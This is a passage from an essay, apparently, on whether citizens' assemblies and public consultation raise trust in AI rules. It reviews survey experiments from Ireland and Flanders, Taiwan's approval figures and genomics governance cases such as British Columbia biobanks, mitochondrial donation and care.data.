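Other private rules are better kept away from legislators. For example, a developer has to decide how its chatbot should answer people who ask which party to vote for. If a parliamentary majority wrote that rule, it would be tempted to favour itself, and winning an election with the chatbot's help would make the problem worse. If the developer decides alone, a few executives can influence millions of voters. A randomly selected panel has no seats to defend and no product to sell, so it may be better suited than either to make this decision.

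The panel would have to be independent of the developer, and the developer would have to commit in advance to following the panel's answer or explaining publicly why it had not. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework of "Democracy Levels", with milestones for organisations that want to make such decisions more democratically. The framework is also meant to help people evaluate these efforts, which matters because a developer that merely listens to a panel has good reason to describe the arrangement in the same words as a developer that has given up some of its power.

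## Whether participation raises trust: the evidence

A government or developer that asks a panel about its AI rules usually hopes people will trust it more afterwards. Surveys and experiments can test this if they measure three things separately. A nurse who spends 19 days in an assembly on the halt rule may come away trusting her government more. Her hospital colleagues, who only read about the assembly, may not react the same way. Any change in trust may also fade before the rule takes effect.

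The colleagues matter most for the trust argument because Rose hopes to restore confidence across a whole country. If participation changed only the participants, it would barely reduce public distrust.

### People who take part

Earlier research surveyed members of mini-publics just before and just after they met, and found that they tend to change in the short run. They may learn more, shift their opinions or trust political institutions more. Van der Does and Jacquet's *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (2021), a systematic review of 60 studies from 1999 to 2018, examined whether such changes last and whether they extend to people who did not take part. Some findings consistently pointed to lasting effects on participants, but the evidence for most effects was still tentative because little research existed.

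A survey taken at the end of an assembly probably overstates how much participation raises trust. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites evidence that participants' trust rises because they feel that others take their views seriously and represent them fairly. But the government has not yet replied to the recommendations at that point, so participants have had no chance to be disappointed by its response.

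A before-and-after survey also cannot separate the assembly's effect from the effects of other events in the same period. Over eleven months a country may change its government or enter a recession. Organisers who use a two-stage lottery could solve this problem quite cheaply, because they already have a list of people who accepted the invitation but were not selected in the second draw. Those people were just as willing to take part, so organisers could match them with assembly members of the same age, gender and region and survey both groups a year later. Any difference in trust would probably come from the assembly.

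### People who only hear about it

Germann and colleagues tested the effect on everyone else with an experiment in Ireland, where a majority of voters have heard of citizens' assemblies. In the winter of 2020–21 they asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay every adult €200 a week, replace most other benefits and raise taxes to cover the cost. Each person then read a fictional account of how the country had decided, and in every version the decision went against the view that person had just given. The researchers designed it this way because people who get their way tend to accept a decision however it was made.

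A third of the respondents read that no assembly had met. Another third read that an assembly had agreed with them but that the final decision went against them. The rest read that an assembly had recommended against their view and that the final decision followed its advice. Within each group, half read that parliament had made the final decision and half read that voters had made it in a referendum.

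Respondents then rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the result, each from 0 to 10. On average, an assembly raised the fairness rating by 0.70 points and acceptance by 0.36. These effects are real but modest. The effect on acceptance is about 14% of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to roughly the 56th percentile. If the software firm's owner reacted like the average respondent, an assembly would make her slightly more willing to accept the halt rule.

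A referendum had a much larger effect, raising perceived fairness by 1.47 points and acceptance by 1.15. The average fairness rating was 4.7 when parliament decided alone, 5.9 when it followed an assembly's advice, 6.3 after a referendum with no assembly, and 6.9 when voters confirmed an assembly's recommendation. If perceived fairness were the only aim, a country that could afford only an assembly or a referendum should hold the referendum, at least on questions that come up rarely enough to put to a vote.

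Assemblies produced gains only among people who distrusted politicians, defined as those who rated their trust in them at 5 or less out of 10. This is encouraging for Rose, who wants to win back the distrustful. But Germann and colleagues advise caution, because splitting a sample makes its results less reliable.

The decision went against every respondent, so the gains cannot come from getting their way. The experiment doesn't show how people react when they get the decision they wanted, but Germann and colleagues cite Dutch experiments by Werner and Marien in which an assembly made both welcome and unwelcome decisions seem fairer.

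Letting participants select themselves may raise trust as much as a mini-public does. In a survey experiment reported in Jacobs and Kaufmann's *The right kind of participation?*, people thought a process with a mini-public was more legitimate than one without participation, but no more legitimate than one with self-selected participants. An open consultation on the halt rule costs much less than an assembly, but it would attract more comments from AI companies than from nurses. If the public considers both processes equally legitimate, its approval is a poor guide to which is better.

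### When the government rejects the advice

In the Irish experiment, an assembly raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points when its advice prevailed and by 0.45 points when its advice was overturned. Acceptance rose by 0.58 points when the advice prevailed but showed no clear change when it was overturned. Whether parliament or the voters overturned the advice made no clear difference.

This comparison is ambiguous because all the respondents lost, so every assembly that got its way had disagreed with them and every assembly that failed had agreed with them. Someone who learns that ordinary people heard the evidence and reached the opposite conclusion may become less sure of her own view, which would make losing easier to accept. Germann and colleagues found that no group of respondents changed sides more often than the others, but a person can become less sure without changing sides.

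Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, avoided this problem in an experiment with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Respondents first ranked eight transport measures, such as new bicycle lanes. They then read mock newspaper articles about the Flemish government spending an extra €10 million. In some versions, the government had asked 50 randomly selected citizens to recommend two measures, and then adopted both, one or neither. In the comparison version reported here, it decided after internal discussion. A computer chose the measures at random, so on average respondents were equally likely to see their favourites adopted in each version. Differences in responses between versions therefore come from the process and not from a more popular result.

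The table compares the effects in the two experiments. Each figure is a change from the version without an assembly, and the scales differ in length.

| What respondents rated | Ireland, scale 0–10 | Flanders, scale 1–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, advice adopted | +0.96 | +0.64 |
| Fairness, advice rejected | +0.45 | −0.64 |
| Acceptance, advice adopted | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| Acceptance, advice rejected | no clear effect | −0.53 |
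| Trust in government on this issue, advice adopted | not measured | +0.20 |
| Trust in government on this issue, advice rejected | not measured | −0.26 |
| Trust in government generally, advice adopted | not measured | no clear effect |
| Trust in government generally, advice rejected | not measured | −0.24 |

In both experiments, an assembly helped when the government followed its advice. When the government didn't, the Irish respondents were no less satisfied than if there had been no assembly, while the Flemish ones trusted the government less. Differences between the samples might explain this, since the Irish group included only people on the losing side of the decision and the Flemish panel had too many older, male and highly educated members. But I would not put much weight on any single explanation.

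The lower half of the table matters more for the trust argument, because finding one decision fair is a much smaller step than trusting the institution that made it. Even when the Flemish government took all the advice, people trusted it only a little more on transport, and not detectably more in general.

Van Dijk and Lefevere suggest that people may take the effort of convening an assembly as a promise to listen, even when they have been told that its advice is not binding. They cite an experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse in which one person divided $20 between himself and a respondent, keeping $17. Respondents who had spoken to him before he decided rated him as less fair and were less satisfied than those who had no chance to speak, although both groups received the same amount.

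If the Flemish figures held in practice, the average effect of assemblies would depend on how often governments follow them. In an OECD count of 55 mini-publics, which Van Dijk and Lefevere cite, about four in ten saw all their recommendations implemented, five in ten saw some of them implemented and one in ten saw none. Adopting only one of the two measures lowered the Flemish ratings by between 0.15 and 0.32 points, depending on the question. Taking the smallest of those losses, the expected change in trust on the issue is

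0.4 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.26 ≈ −0.02.

That is practically zero on a seven-point scale, though slightly negative, and a larger loss from partial adoption would push it lower. The calculation is rough, because it applies one experiment's results to many countries and the result for partial adoption was exploratory. Still, it shows that a government cannot expect to gain trust just by holding an assembly if it then treats the advice as governments usually do.

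### The French climate convention

The French government took only part of the advice of its Citizens' Convention for Climate. Germann and colleagues cite a count by the political scientist Dimitri Courant, who found that the government rejected 53% of the recommendations and watered down or otherwise modified another 37%, which leaves about one in ten accepted unchanged.

If French people react like the Flemish respondents, many would trust their government less than if it had never held the convention. If they react like the Irish respondents, the convention did no harm but brought little of the hoped-for benefit. Neither experiment fits the French case closely. Respondents in Flanders read about measures that the government either adopted or replaced, while more than a third of the French recommendations survived in altered form. Germann and colleagues say that existing experiments cannot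 show how people respond to altered recommendations. A citizen who wanted a strict measure might be glad to get half of it, or might feel that officials had used the convention's name for a policy of their own.

The percentages also give every recommendation equal weight, however important it was. People who disliked a proposal were presumably relieved when it was rejected. To learn how the refusals changed public trust, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly, including some who had followed the convention closely and some who had barely heard of it.

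The French record also points to a practical difficulty for AI rules. Suppose an assembly recommends halting training if one in ten break-in attempts succeeds, and ministers, under pressure from developers, set the threshold at one in four. They have modified the recommendation rather than rejected it, and can truthfully say that a halt rule exists because of the assembly, but the nurse may see it as a betrayal. A legislature could avoid this by promising in advance to adopt whatever the assembly decides, but it would then face Lafont's objection that everyone outside the assembly has to defer blindly. Requiring legislators to explain a rejection in public might soften the reaction, but neither experiment varied whether the government gave reasons, so they don't show how much this would help.

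### Who hears, and for how long

Experiments require participants to read about the assembly, which most people would not otherwise do. Jelle Turkenburg studied four real Dutch cases for his doctorate at the University of Twente, which published a summary in 2026. In three of them, in Amsterdam and Enschede, residents voted on parts of the municipal budget. The fourth was a citizens' assembly in the province of Drenthe. About three-quarters of the people he surveyed were broadly aware of the process near them, but they often knew only that there had been a vote and were largely unaware of the discussion before it and the results.

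In most of the cases, people who knew more about the process did not trust politics more as a result. Those who understood how it worked and what came of it judged the process itself more favourably, but this did not raise political trust among the wider public. Some interviewees called the process "pseudocracy", and one spoke of having a say over a patch of grass while others made the real decisions elsewhere.

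The people most likely to know about these processes were already interested in politics or already trusted it. This weakens the most hopeful result from Ireland, where only distrustful people responded to an assembly. Suppose hearing about an assembly raises a distrustful person's fairness rating by one point, but only one in five distrustful people hears about it. Their average gain is then 0.2 points. Better publicity would raise that figure, but more people would also hear when ministers reject an assembly's advice.

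After answering the Irish questionnaire, 22% of respondents could not correctly say whether the story they had just read involved an assembly. The results were similar among the roughly 40% who remembered the whole story, so inattention does not account for the effect. But if people forget this quickly, it is doubtful that a newspaper article about an assembly still influences its readers months later.

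Survey experiments like these measure reactions within minutes, so they cannot show how long the effects last. They also describe only a single decision. Germann and colleagues warn that governments could face a backlash if they repeatedly ignore assemblies, but no experiment has tested this. A country that holds an assembly on AI every year and discards most of its advice might gain trust at first and lose it later.

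### Taiwan's rise to 70%

Defenders of participation often cite Taiwan, where support for the government rose from 9% to 70% within six years, according to Tang, who served in the government for most of that period. By this account, the government chose to trust its citizens after the Sunflower Movement, the 2014 protests in which students occupied parliament, and citizens came to trust it in return. One of the means was vTaiwan, an online process for discussing policy.

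The two percentages describe different presidents. In another interview, Tang explains that the 9% was President Ma Ying-jeou's approval rating in 2014. Tang says the later figure was the presidential approval rating in 2020, when Tsai Ing-wen was president and had 71% approval. Approving of a president is also different from trusting a government, since someone may approve of Tsai but think her ministries are hopeless.

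Polls from other years show that the result depends heavily on the dates chosen. In August 2017, a Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation survey reported in the Taipei Times (2017) put Tsai's approval at 29.8%, her lowest as president up to then. Three months earlier, an online poll of young voters, also reported in the Taipei Times (2017), had found that only 18.4% supported her. Support for her successor, Lai Ching-te, fell to 32.7% in September 2025, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan poll shows president’s support crashes to 32.7%* (2025).

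| Date | Approval | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9% | President Ma |
| May 2017 | 18.4% | President Tsai, among young voters |
| August 2017 | 29.8% | President Tsai |
| 2020 | 71% | President Tsai |
| September 2025 | 32.7% | President Lai |

The comparison from 2014 to 2020 starts at a very low point and ends near a peak. A comparison from 2020 to 2025 would show a drop of 38 points, which would be equally poor evidence that participation destroys trust. In August 2017, three years after the Sunflower Movement, Tsai was less popular than when she took office, so if participation was raising approval throughout, something else was lowering it by more.

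Other events explain the later rise at least as well. *Opinion polling on the Tsai Ing-wen presidency*, an online encyclopedia article, attributes it to events in Hong Kong shortly before the 2020 election and then Taiwan's success against Covid-19. Voters who feared China or were grateful that the government had contained the virus had reasons to approve of Tsai even if they had never heard of vTaiwan. Personal popularity also matters a great deal. In the August 2017 poll, Taipei's mayor, Ko Wen-je, had a nationwide approval rating of about 70%.

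Tang would probably reply that participation helped to defeat the virus. Anybody could ring the toll-free number 1922 with questions or complaints about the pandemic measures, and Tang reports that approval of the command centre in charge was over 90%. The hotline plausibly uncovered problems early and made people more willing to cooperate. But a hotline is very different from an assembly, and the centre might have been nearly as popular for its results alone.

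The figures also vary between accounts. In another conversation, Tang says that trust was still at 20% in 2018, that it took almost eight years to reach 60%, and that Tsai left office at almost 70%. The encyclopedia article puts Tsai's final approval rating at over 50%. These numbers may come from different pollsters asking different questions, in which case they should not be treated as a single trend.

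The fall in Lai's ratings doesn't refute Tang either. The South China Morning Post linked his low ratings in the summer of 2025 to a failed campaign to recall opposition legislators, a typhoon and American tariffs. A typhoon can lower a president's ratings, and a pandemic can raise them, whatever his government does about participation. To isolate the effect of participation, researchers would need a comparison group. If some ministries had adopted vTaiwan years before others, for example, they could have tracked trust in each ministry over the same months, with the same president and the same epidemic.

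### What the trust argument needs

The Irish respondents judged a basic income and the Flemish respondents judged transport spending, so it's uncertain how far their answers carry over to frontier AI. In the Irish experiment, an assembly had about the same effect however important people thought the issue was and however strong their opinions were, which is encouraging. But Van Dijk and Lefevere chose transport partly because people experience it every day and can judge the alternatives. Few people can judge a danger threshold that way, so the public may rely more on the process, or may doubt that ninety residents could understand the question at all. Both experiments also concerned governments, so they don't show how people would react to a panel that a developer had set up for its own rules.

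A good test for AI would describe the same halt rule to everyone and vary only how it was made: by the legislature alone, by an independent expert regulator, through an open consultation, or through an assembly whose advice the legislature adopts, weakens or rejects. Respondents who oppose the rule matter most, since the others would accept it anyway. The assembly would have to win more acceptance than the regulator and the consultation, which are cheaper, even after accounting for how often the legislature is likely to reject its advice. Researchers should then survey the same people again after six months.

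The best reply to Badano's objection was that rules need trust to work, so the evidence would have to link assemblies to what people do once a rule is in force, not just to whether they accept it in a questionnaire. One could compare AI rules made with and without assemblies, measuring how long each rule lasts and how many staff report violations, though it would take years to gather enough rules for a fair comparison.

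Finally, the trust would have to go to institutions that deserve it. Researchers could test this by having half of their respondents read about a regulator that reruns developers' tests, and the other half about one that relies on developers' own summaries. If an assembly raised trust in both by the same amount, it would be helping the bad regulator as much as the good one. If it raised trust only in the good one, people would be using what the assembly had revealed. The difference between the assembly's effects on trust in the two regulators might well be small. If it were 14% of a standard deviation, as small as the Irish effect on acceptance, researchers would need about 6,400 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting it, nearly five times as many as took part in Ireland.

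## What genomics governance shows

Unlike the survey experiments on trust, the four genomics cases here involved real decisions, some more than fifteen years old, in which organisations had to respond to what the public told them. None of the cases was an experiment, so they cannot prove what participation causes, but we can compare the organisers' aims with the results.

### Biobanks in British Columbia

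A biobank is a large collection of human tissue, usually linked to health records, that researchers use to study disease. A patient who has a tumour removed may leave behind tissue that a biobank could use, though she has probably never heard of biobanks. In 2007 and again in 2009, researchers at the University of British Columbia recruited 25 residents of the province to spend two weekends discussing how biobanks should be run. Participedia's *Biobanking in British Columbia* (2009) lists the speakers the residents questioned, including a scientist, a privacy lawyer, a disability advocate and the indigenous chair of a tribal ethics board.

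| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Random telephone calls | Letters to random households, then a second lottery among those who replied |
| People who stayed to the end | 21 | 23 |
| Main task | Design an imaginary biobank for the province | Advise the BC BioLibrary, which collects tissue for several biobanks, on five topics |
| Small groups | Each wrote its own recommendations | Members only exchanged views |
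| Result | Broad principles | Specific recommendations, each put to a vote |

The organisers of the 2007 discussion deliberately let the Canadian participants talk about whatever worried them. According to *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance*, critics had complained that earlier consultations on UK Biobank, a national collection, did not let the public set the agenda or question the project's core assumptions. The Canadian participants all agreed that the province should have a biobank, that a body independent of both funders and researchers should govern it, and that standard procedures would help research and privacy.

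Much of the rest was too general to use. One recommendation was to protect donors' privacy without hampering research too much, and Burgess, O'Doherty and Secko admit in *Human tissue biobanking in B.C* that this restates a dilemma the experts already knew about. Participants also kept disagreeing about when new research needs consent, as Secko, Preto and Niemeyer report in *Informed consent in biobank research*. Badano cites that study when he uses consent as his example of a question with several "correct-enough" answers. Four days of discussion did not lead people to a single answer, which fits his view, but people can also disagree about a question that has a single correct answer.

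The organisers wrote a workbook of set questions for the 2009 forum. *Synthesising the outputs of deliberation* (O'Doherty, 2013) explains that this kept participants to matters on which the BioLibrary's managers could act. The organisers picked points where the managers were unsure what was right, and checked them against the concerns people had raised in 2007. O'Doherty recognises that a forum with a narrow agenda may look like a rubber stamp. Holding an open discussion before a structured one seems a good way to reduce that risk, though it took two years.

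The second group gave a much more precise answer on consent. Participants supported research on anonymised samples without the donor's consent if the samples came from existing archives, but not if hospitals were collecting new ones (O'Doherty, Hawkins and Burgess, 2012, *Involving citizens in the ethics of biobank research*). A poll that only asked whether people approve of research without consent would have missed this distinction.

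It is harder to tell what the BioLibrary did with the advice. It had already committed to involving the public, and Burgess and colleagues say that the deliberations affected its practices, but they don't specify which ones. A good test would be what happened to one rule in its protocol. *Evolutionary concepts in biobanking* (Watson, Wilson-McManus and colleagues 2009) describes how a hospital could keep a patient's tissue for up to 90 days after surgery while staff sought her consent. If they could not reach her, they could remove identifying information from the sample and pass it to an approved biobank. This allowed new tissue to be used without consent, which is close to what the 2009 participants declined to support. Watson and colleagues wrote the paper before analysis of the forum's results was complete. If the BioLibrary later dropped the rule because of the forum, that would show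 real influence, whereas keeping it would show that participants had little influence where patients had the most at stake.

O'Doherty and Burgess (2009), in *Engaging the Public on Biobanks*, say that "democratic deficits" in biobank policy motivated the first public event. Lawyers, ethicists and medical researchers had dominated the debate, while other people lived with the results. This is close to the legitimacy argument. The BioLibrary was more concerned with trust. Watson and colleagues considered public confidence crucial to the "social sustainability" of biobanking, and pointed to British scandals over organs kept by hospitals, after which restoring confidence took legal reform. They also reported that the two events had helped them with ethics boards and doctors, because the public's wishes were in line with the BioLibrary's vision.

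Badano names O'Doherty and Hawkins, who wrote about the design of the 2009 event, among the writers who use several justifications without distinguishing them. The 90-day rule shows why the distinction matters. An organisation that owes patients a share in the decision has to tell them whether the rule changed and why, but one that only wants their trust can announce that the public broadly agrees with it without mentioning the rule.

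The results support the legitimacy argument in one respect. In *Biobank governance*, Hawkins and O'Doherty found that participants saw governance as a way to achieve trust through accountability, transparency and control. They wanted to be able to check on biobanks rather than just be reassured about them. The results give more limited support to the epistemic argument. The first event was partly meant to prove that randomly chosen people can give informed advice on complicated biotechnology, and the advice on consent suggests that they can. But nobody asked participants which line of research would succeed, so Badano's doubts about lay competence on scientific questions remain.

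There is also a little evidence for the civic-virtue argument. The BioLibrary invited one participant from 2007 to join its oversight committee, and one from 2009 joined a national ethics advisory committee. They were two of the 44 people who finished, and neither would have had the chance without the events.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause heart and liver disease or death in infancy. Ministers said in July 2013 that one in 6,500 babies is born with such a disease (Parallel Parliament, *Mitochondria replacement*, 2013). During fertility treatment, doctors can replace the mother's faulty mitochondria with healthy ones from a donor, but at the time British law did not let clinics offer this to patients.

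The government asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, to find out what people thought. Its chair, Lisa Jardine, said the task was to "take the public temperature", according to the Progress Educational Trust. The Science Media Centre's *results of the HFEA public consultation* reports that the HFEA gathered public and professional opinion in several ways before the consultation closed in December 2012. One was an online questionnaire open to anybody. A group that opposed the techniques urged its supporters to fill it in, arguing that couples could already have healthy children through adoption or egg donation. Such campaigning is legitimate, but it is a good reason not to rely on a questionnaire alone.

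In June 2012 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, published a report on the ethics of mitochondrial replacement. It wanted the arguments fully aired before the consultation began, according to its *HFEA announces advice to Government on mitochondrial replacement techniques*. People who answered the consultation could therefore read a careful account of the dispute that neither side had written.

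In March 2013 the HFEA reported "general support" for the techniques, provided they were safe enough to offer to patients and their use was regulated (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *Draft regulations on mitochondrial replacement techniques echo Council recommendations*). It also said that "only Parliament can take" the decision to change the law (HFEA, *Mitochondria replacement consultation*). In July the government largely accepted the advice, while acknowledging that many respondents had significant ethical reservations. Officials asked a scientific panel to update its safety review, and the government held a further consultation on draft regulations. Parliament approved the regulations in 2015.

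Jardine's description does not match any of Badano's four justifications. Taking the public's temperature informs ministers but gives the public no share in the decision. The whole process satisfies the legitimacy argument better than that phrase suggests, because elected legislators decided in the open after hearing from supporters and opponents. Himmelreich could reasonably use it as an example of elected government being enough, provided it listens first.

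It is unclear how much the consultation affected the government's decision. Opponents were describing the government as proposing to legalise the techniques while the consultation was still open, and it might have legalised them whatever people said. When a consultation supports what ministers want, it cannot show that they would have changed course if most responses had been against them.

The safety conditions do not address the objection of someone who believes that nobody should ever alter genes that pass from one generation to the next. She had several opportunities to raise it, and she can vote against the legislators who rejected it, but the result does not meet Badano's standard of a decision acceptable to every citizen. She can live with this rule more easily than she might with others, because no one has to use the treatment and it poses no obvious danger to people who don't.

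### The collapse of care.data

The care.data programme involved no public deliberation. The National Health Service (NHS) in England sent households a leaflet about a national database of patients' medical records. The database would support patients' care and help officials monitor results, and researchers would use anonymised versions. The programme's managers justified the database only by saying it would be useful. Existing law allowed all of this, but patients and doctors objected, two reports condemned the programme, and the government scrapped it in 2016.

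In one of the reports, Fiona Caldicott called for better technical standards, published procedures for disclosing data and an easy way to opt out. But according to *Mobilising Public Expertise in Health Research Regulation*, people probably lost trust because they suddenly discovered that others had already decided how to weigh their privacy against research, a problem that such measures do not address.

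Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods gave the best-known explanation in a 2015 article, *The social licence for research*. They argue that legal authority was not enough, because society expects more of some activities than the law requires. Toh (2025), in *Democratic public involvement and social license*, derives three conditions for a social licence from their work:

1. **Reciprocity.** Communication has to go both ways.
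2. **Protection against exploitation.** People who contribute must keep some control and not end up worse off.
3. **Benefit to society.** The research must clearly serve the public.

Care.data plausibly fell short on each. Its leaflet was one-way communication. A patient who had told her doctor about a miscarriage to get treatment would now have that information shared with people she had never met. The plan also extended access to commercial partners, so she could not be sure whether her record would help other patients or a company's profits. The law settled who was allowed to use the data, but it gave her no reason to think the arrangement was fair. The programme also relied on doctors, and being lawful was of little use after it lost their cooperation.

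This is good evidence that rules need trust to work, but weaker evidence that participation would have supplied that trust. *Mobilising Public Expertise in Health Research Regulation* suggests only that deliberation before the announcement might have prevented some of the damage. Deliberation might also have led to a different programme, such as one that excluded companies, or to a recommendation that the NHS drop the idea.

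Care.data had no deliberation and collapsed, while mitochondrial donation had a long consultation and became law, but the two differ in too many other ways to show that consultation explains the outcomes. Mitochondrial donation offered a few families a treatment they could refuse, whereas care.data would have used almost everybody's records unless they objected.

The collapse was not necessarily a bad result. Distrust did great harm if the database would have saved many lives at little risk, but it protected patients if companies would have misused the records. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods explain why people resisted. Whether the programme should have continued is a separate question, which Badano thinks should come first.

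### The jury on genome editing

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced at a summit in Hong Kong that he had edited the genomes of twin girls. The announcement overshadowed a session by Anna Middleton, a British researcher who studies public trust in genomics. She later helped organise a UK citizens' jury on human genome editing, which met for four days in 2022. Her main reason for involving the public is also the first of Badano's justifications. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *From across the Atlantic, a novel approach to involving the public*, she thinks people may lose trust in science if scientists alone decide how to use ethically difficult technologies.

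The jurors considered whether the government should think about changing the law so that doctors could edit embryos to prevent serious genetic conditions. Seventeen of 21 agreed that a discussion should take place soon and that the government should consider a change. The Institute also describes the jury as having 22 members, and does not explain the difference. No government had commissioned the jury, so none was obliged to respond. A minister could also meet the recommendation by briefly considering a change and rejecting it.

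All the jurors had first-hand experience of genetic conditions. The Innovative Genomics Institute considers them uniquely well placed to judge the ethical, social and practical questions, and on some questions they surely are. As in Dewey's version of the epistemic argument, someone who has cared for a child with a severe inherited disease knows what "severe" means in daily life, which a geneticist may not.

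But a jury chosen this way cannot tell us what the country would think after hearing the evidence. Suppose one person in ten has such experience and 80% of them favour a change in the law, compared with half of everyone else. Support in the whole population is then 53%, but a jury drawn only from the first group would report 80%. Such a jury might also be more hostile to the change than the public, because some people with inherited conditions resent the idea that doctors should prevent lives like theirs.

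*Mobilising Public Expertise in Health Research Regulation* describes three ways to choose a deliberating group. Organisers can match the group to the population, give each relevant group the same number of seats, or give extra seats to groups that usually go unheard. In California, organisers of deliberations on biobanks made sure to include people who spoke only Spanish, because research regulation had often left them out. Giving such groups extra seats is a good way to correct an imbalance, but giving all the seats to people with experience of one issue excludes everyone with a different kind of stake in the law.

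The chapter also separates what people know as patients from what they think as members of the public. Patients can advise on care and research into their condition, but decisions about the public interest need a wider range of experience. Whether the law should ever allow embryo editing is a decision about the public interest. Under the legitimacy argument, a man who has no genetic disease in his family but objects to embryo editing on deeply held religious grounds has the same share of authority as any juror, so the jury could not have authorised a change in the law on his behalf.

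It could still do what Lafont wants from assemblies, which is to draw the public's attention to a question and give reasons for taking it up. The jurors' experience is an advantage here, because they might offer reasons that legislators have not thought of. A jury deciding on the law itself would be better drawn from the whole population, with evidence from people who have genetic conditions and perhaps some extra seats for them.

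### Democratic involvement and lasting acceptance

Writers on genomics have often combined several reasons for involving the public. Avard, Bucci and colleagues (2009), whom Badano also criticises, begin from the practical point that biobanks need society's support, money and cooperation. According to *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance*, organisers of early consultations typically sought both legitimacy and public trust. More recent writers try to explain how the two are connected.

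Toh, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, distinguishes two justifications for involving the public in research. The democratic justification is that people affected by research have a right to influence it. The pragmatic one is that involving them improves the research and reduces the risk of a backlash. Toh proposes that democratic involvement is better at keeping a social licence over time, because it meets all three conditions for one by benefiting society, sharing power and protecting people from exploitation, while pragmatic involvement meets only the first. Toh cites Lucy Frith's 2023 argument that even the pragmatic benefits are easiest to get by making research more democratic.

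This does not contradict Badano, who asks what justifies participation, while Toh asks what kind of participation people will keep accepting. But if Toh is right, Badano's separation matters less for design. If the trust gained from a late, well-publicised event soon wears off, an organiser who cares only about trust should still involve people early and let them change things, much as someone with democratic motives would.

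The evidence for this is thin so far, and Toh presents the link as a proposition that still needs support. Part of the link is nearly true by definition, because Toh describes reciprocity as genuine co-creation with the public throughout the research, which is almost what democratic involvement means. A proper test would need a separate measure of acceptance, such as how many donors withdrew after a data leak. Researchers could then compare biobanks that shared decisions with biobanks that only consulted.

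The two reasons can lead to different conclusions in Toh's own example, Singapore. Singaporeans have high trust in institutions and tend to defer to experts, and the national programme aims to sequence the genomes of 10% of residents. If people already accept the programme, officials have little immediate reason to share power in order to win acceptance. Toh replies that acceptance may not last, since genomics raises questions about which lives are worth living and affects ethnic communities differently. That may be so, but the reply depends on a prediction, whereas Badano's argument entitles Singaporeans to a share in making the rules even if their trust never wavers.

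His separation also matters when involvement produces an unwelcome answer. Suppose a panel tells a biobank to stop selling access to drug companies, and the biobank expects to lose both income and public favour when research slows down. Managers who shared power to keep their social licence now have a reason to take it back, unlike those who thought people had a right to decide. So it seems best to treat lasting acceptance as a likely benefit of democratic involvement and a reason to do it well, but not as the basis of people's claim to a say.

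### What carries over to frontier AI

Genomics is a useful comparison for frontier AI because it is technical, morally divisive and regulated by the state, but the two fields differ in who holds power and how fast they change.

In genomics, a licensing body usually existed before the public was consulted. The HFEA could carry out Parliament's decision by licensing clinics, and ethics boards already reviewed what biobanks did. Frontier AI has less oversight of this kind. The European Commission can restrict models, but the White House Accord leaves American companies to write their own controls. An assembly on the halt rule might produce a good answer that no official has the power to apply. The Canadian organisers' method still works where some body can act. They found out which decisions the BioLibrary's managers could make, asked about those, and got the managers' commitment beforehand.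 In the United States, an assembly on a mandatory halt would have to direct its recommendations to Congress, or to a state legislature if federal law left it room. If it directed them to a company, it could settle only that company's policy.

The state was also often the funder or the provider. The British government could end care.data because the programme was its own. Companies pay for most frontier AI, but public institutions still choose what they buy. If a health service plans to run patients' records through a frontier model, the lesson of care.data applies almost unchanged. A contract that satisfies data-protection law won't be enough if patients feel that the service has handed their records to a company.

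Refusing to cooperate puts less pressure on the companies that build AI models. A biobank needs people to donate tissue, and care.data needed doctors' cooperation, but a developer can set its danger threshold too high without the public's help. Opponents can block data centres and customers can leave, but neither gives the public much control over a particular threshold. The claim that law is insufficient without social licence therefore applies mainly to uses of AI that depend on public cooperation. For dangerous capabilities, the greater problem is that there may be no law governing them.

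Private ownership also makes agreement harder to reach. Agreement on the use of health data declines when private companies would have access, according to *Research data use in a digital society*, and *Mobilising Public Expertise in Health Research Regulation* reports that deliberations on biobanks have often failed to agree about industry's role. Industry is involved in nearly every question about frontier AI, so an organiser who promises consensus will probably disappoint people. The Canadian facilitators had instructions to record persistent disagreements and the reasons on each side. This practice should transfer well to frontier AI, because a legislator choosing a threshold can use a clear account of why people are divided.

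Genomics also raises cross-border problems, as He Jiankui's announcement showed, but a clinic or tissue bank stays in one place. According to Burgess and colleagues, the British Columbia deliberations have mainly influenced method. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota and the health department of Western Australia both copied the design but recruited local residents, because the views of 25 people in Canada gave them no mandate at home. The same limit applies to AI. An assembly in France can help to justify a French or European rule, but not a rule for a hospital in Lagos. But several countries could put the same question and evidence to their own assemblies. If assemblies in France, Nigeria and Japan all supported similar limits on break-in tests, their governments would have a better basis for a joint rule than any one assembly could provide.

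Finally, genomic applications arrived slowly. The BioLibrary's first collection unit gathered just over 450 samples in 18 months, so advice that came two years after the first event could still shape the project. More than two years passed between the end of the HFEA's consultation and the 2015 regulations. A process that slow would fall far behind AI development, though judgements about how much risk strangers should bear may last longer than judgements about a particular model.

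The legal default mattered as much as the pace. British clinics could not offer mitochondrial donation until Parliament agreed, so the country could debate the technique before clinics used it. The delay was hard on families who wanted the treatment. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, can generally continue training unless a rule stops them. If a citizens' assembly takes eleven months to discuss a danger threshold, models may pass it before the members vote. For the assembly's answer to count, a legislature would have to adopt a temporary limit first, then let the assembly advise on whether to keep, change or remove it.

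## What each justification requires, and how AI processes measure up

A temporary limit on training would give a citizens' assembly time to advise on a danger threshold. How early the assembly should meet, whom it should include and how much weight its advice should carry depend on the reason for holding it.

Badano ends his paper on genomics with this point, and tests it on two design questions, when to involve the public and how much its involvement should affect policy. On his account, a late, well-publicised event may be enough for trust, and participation need not affect policy at all to foster civic virtue. Most supporters of participation would instead want the public involved as early as possible and with as much effect on policy as possible.

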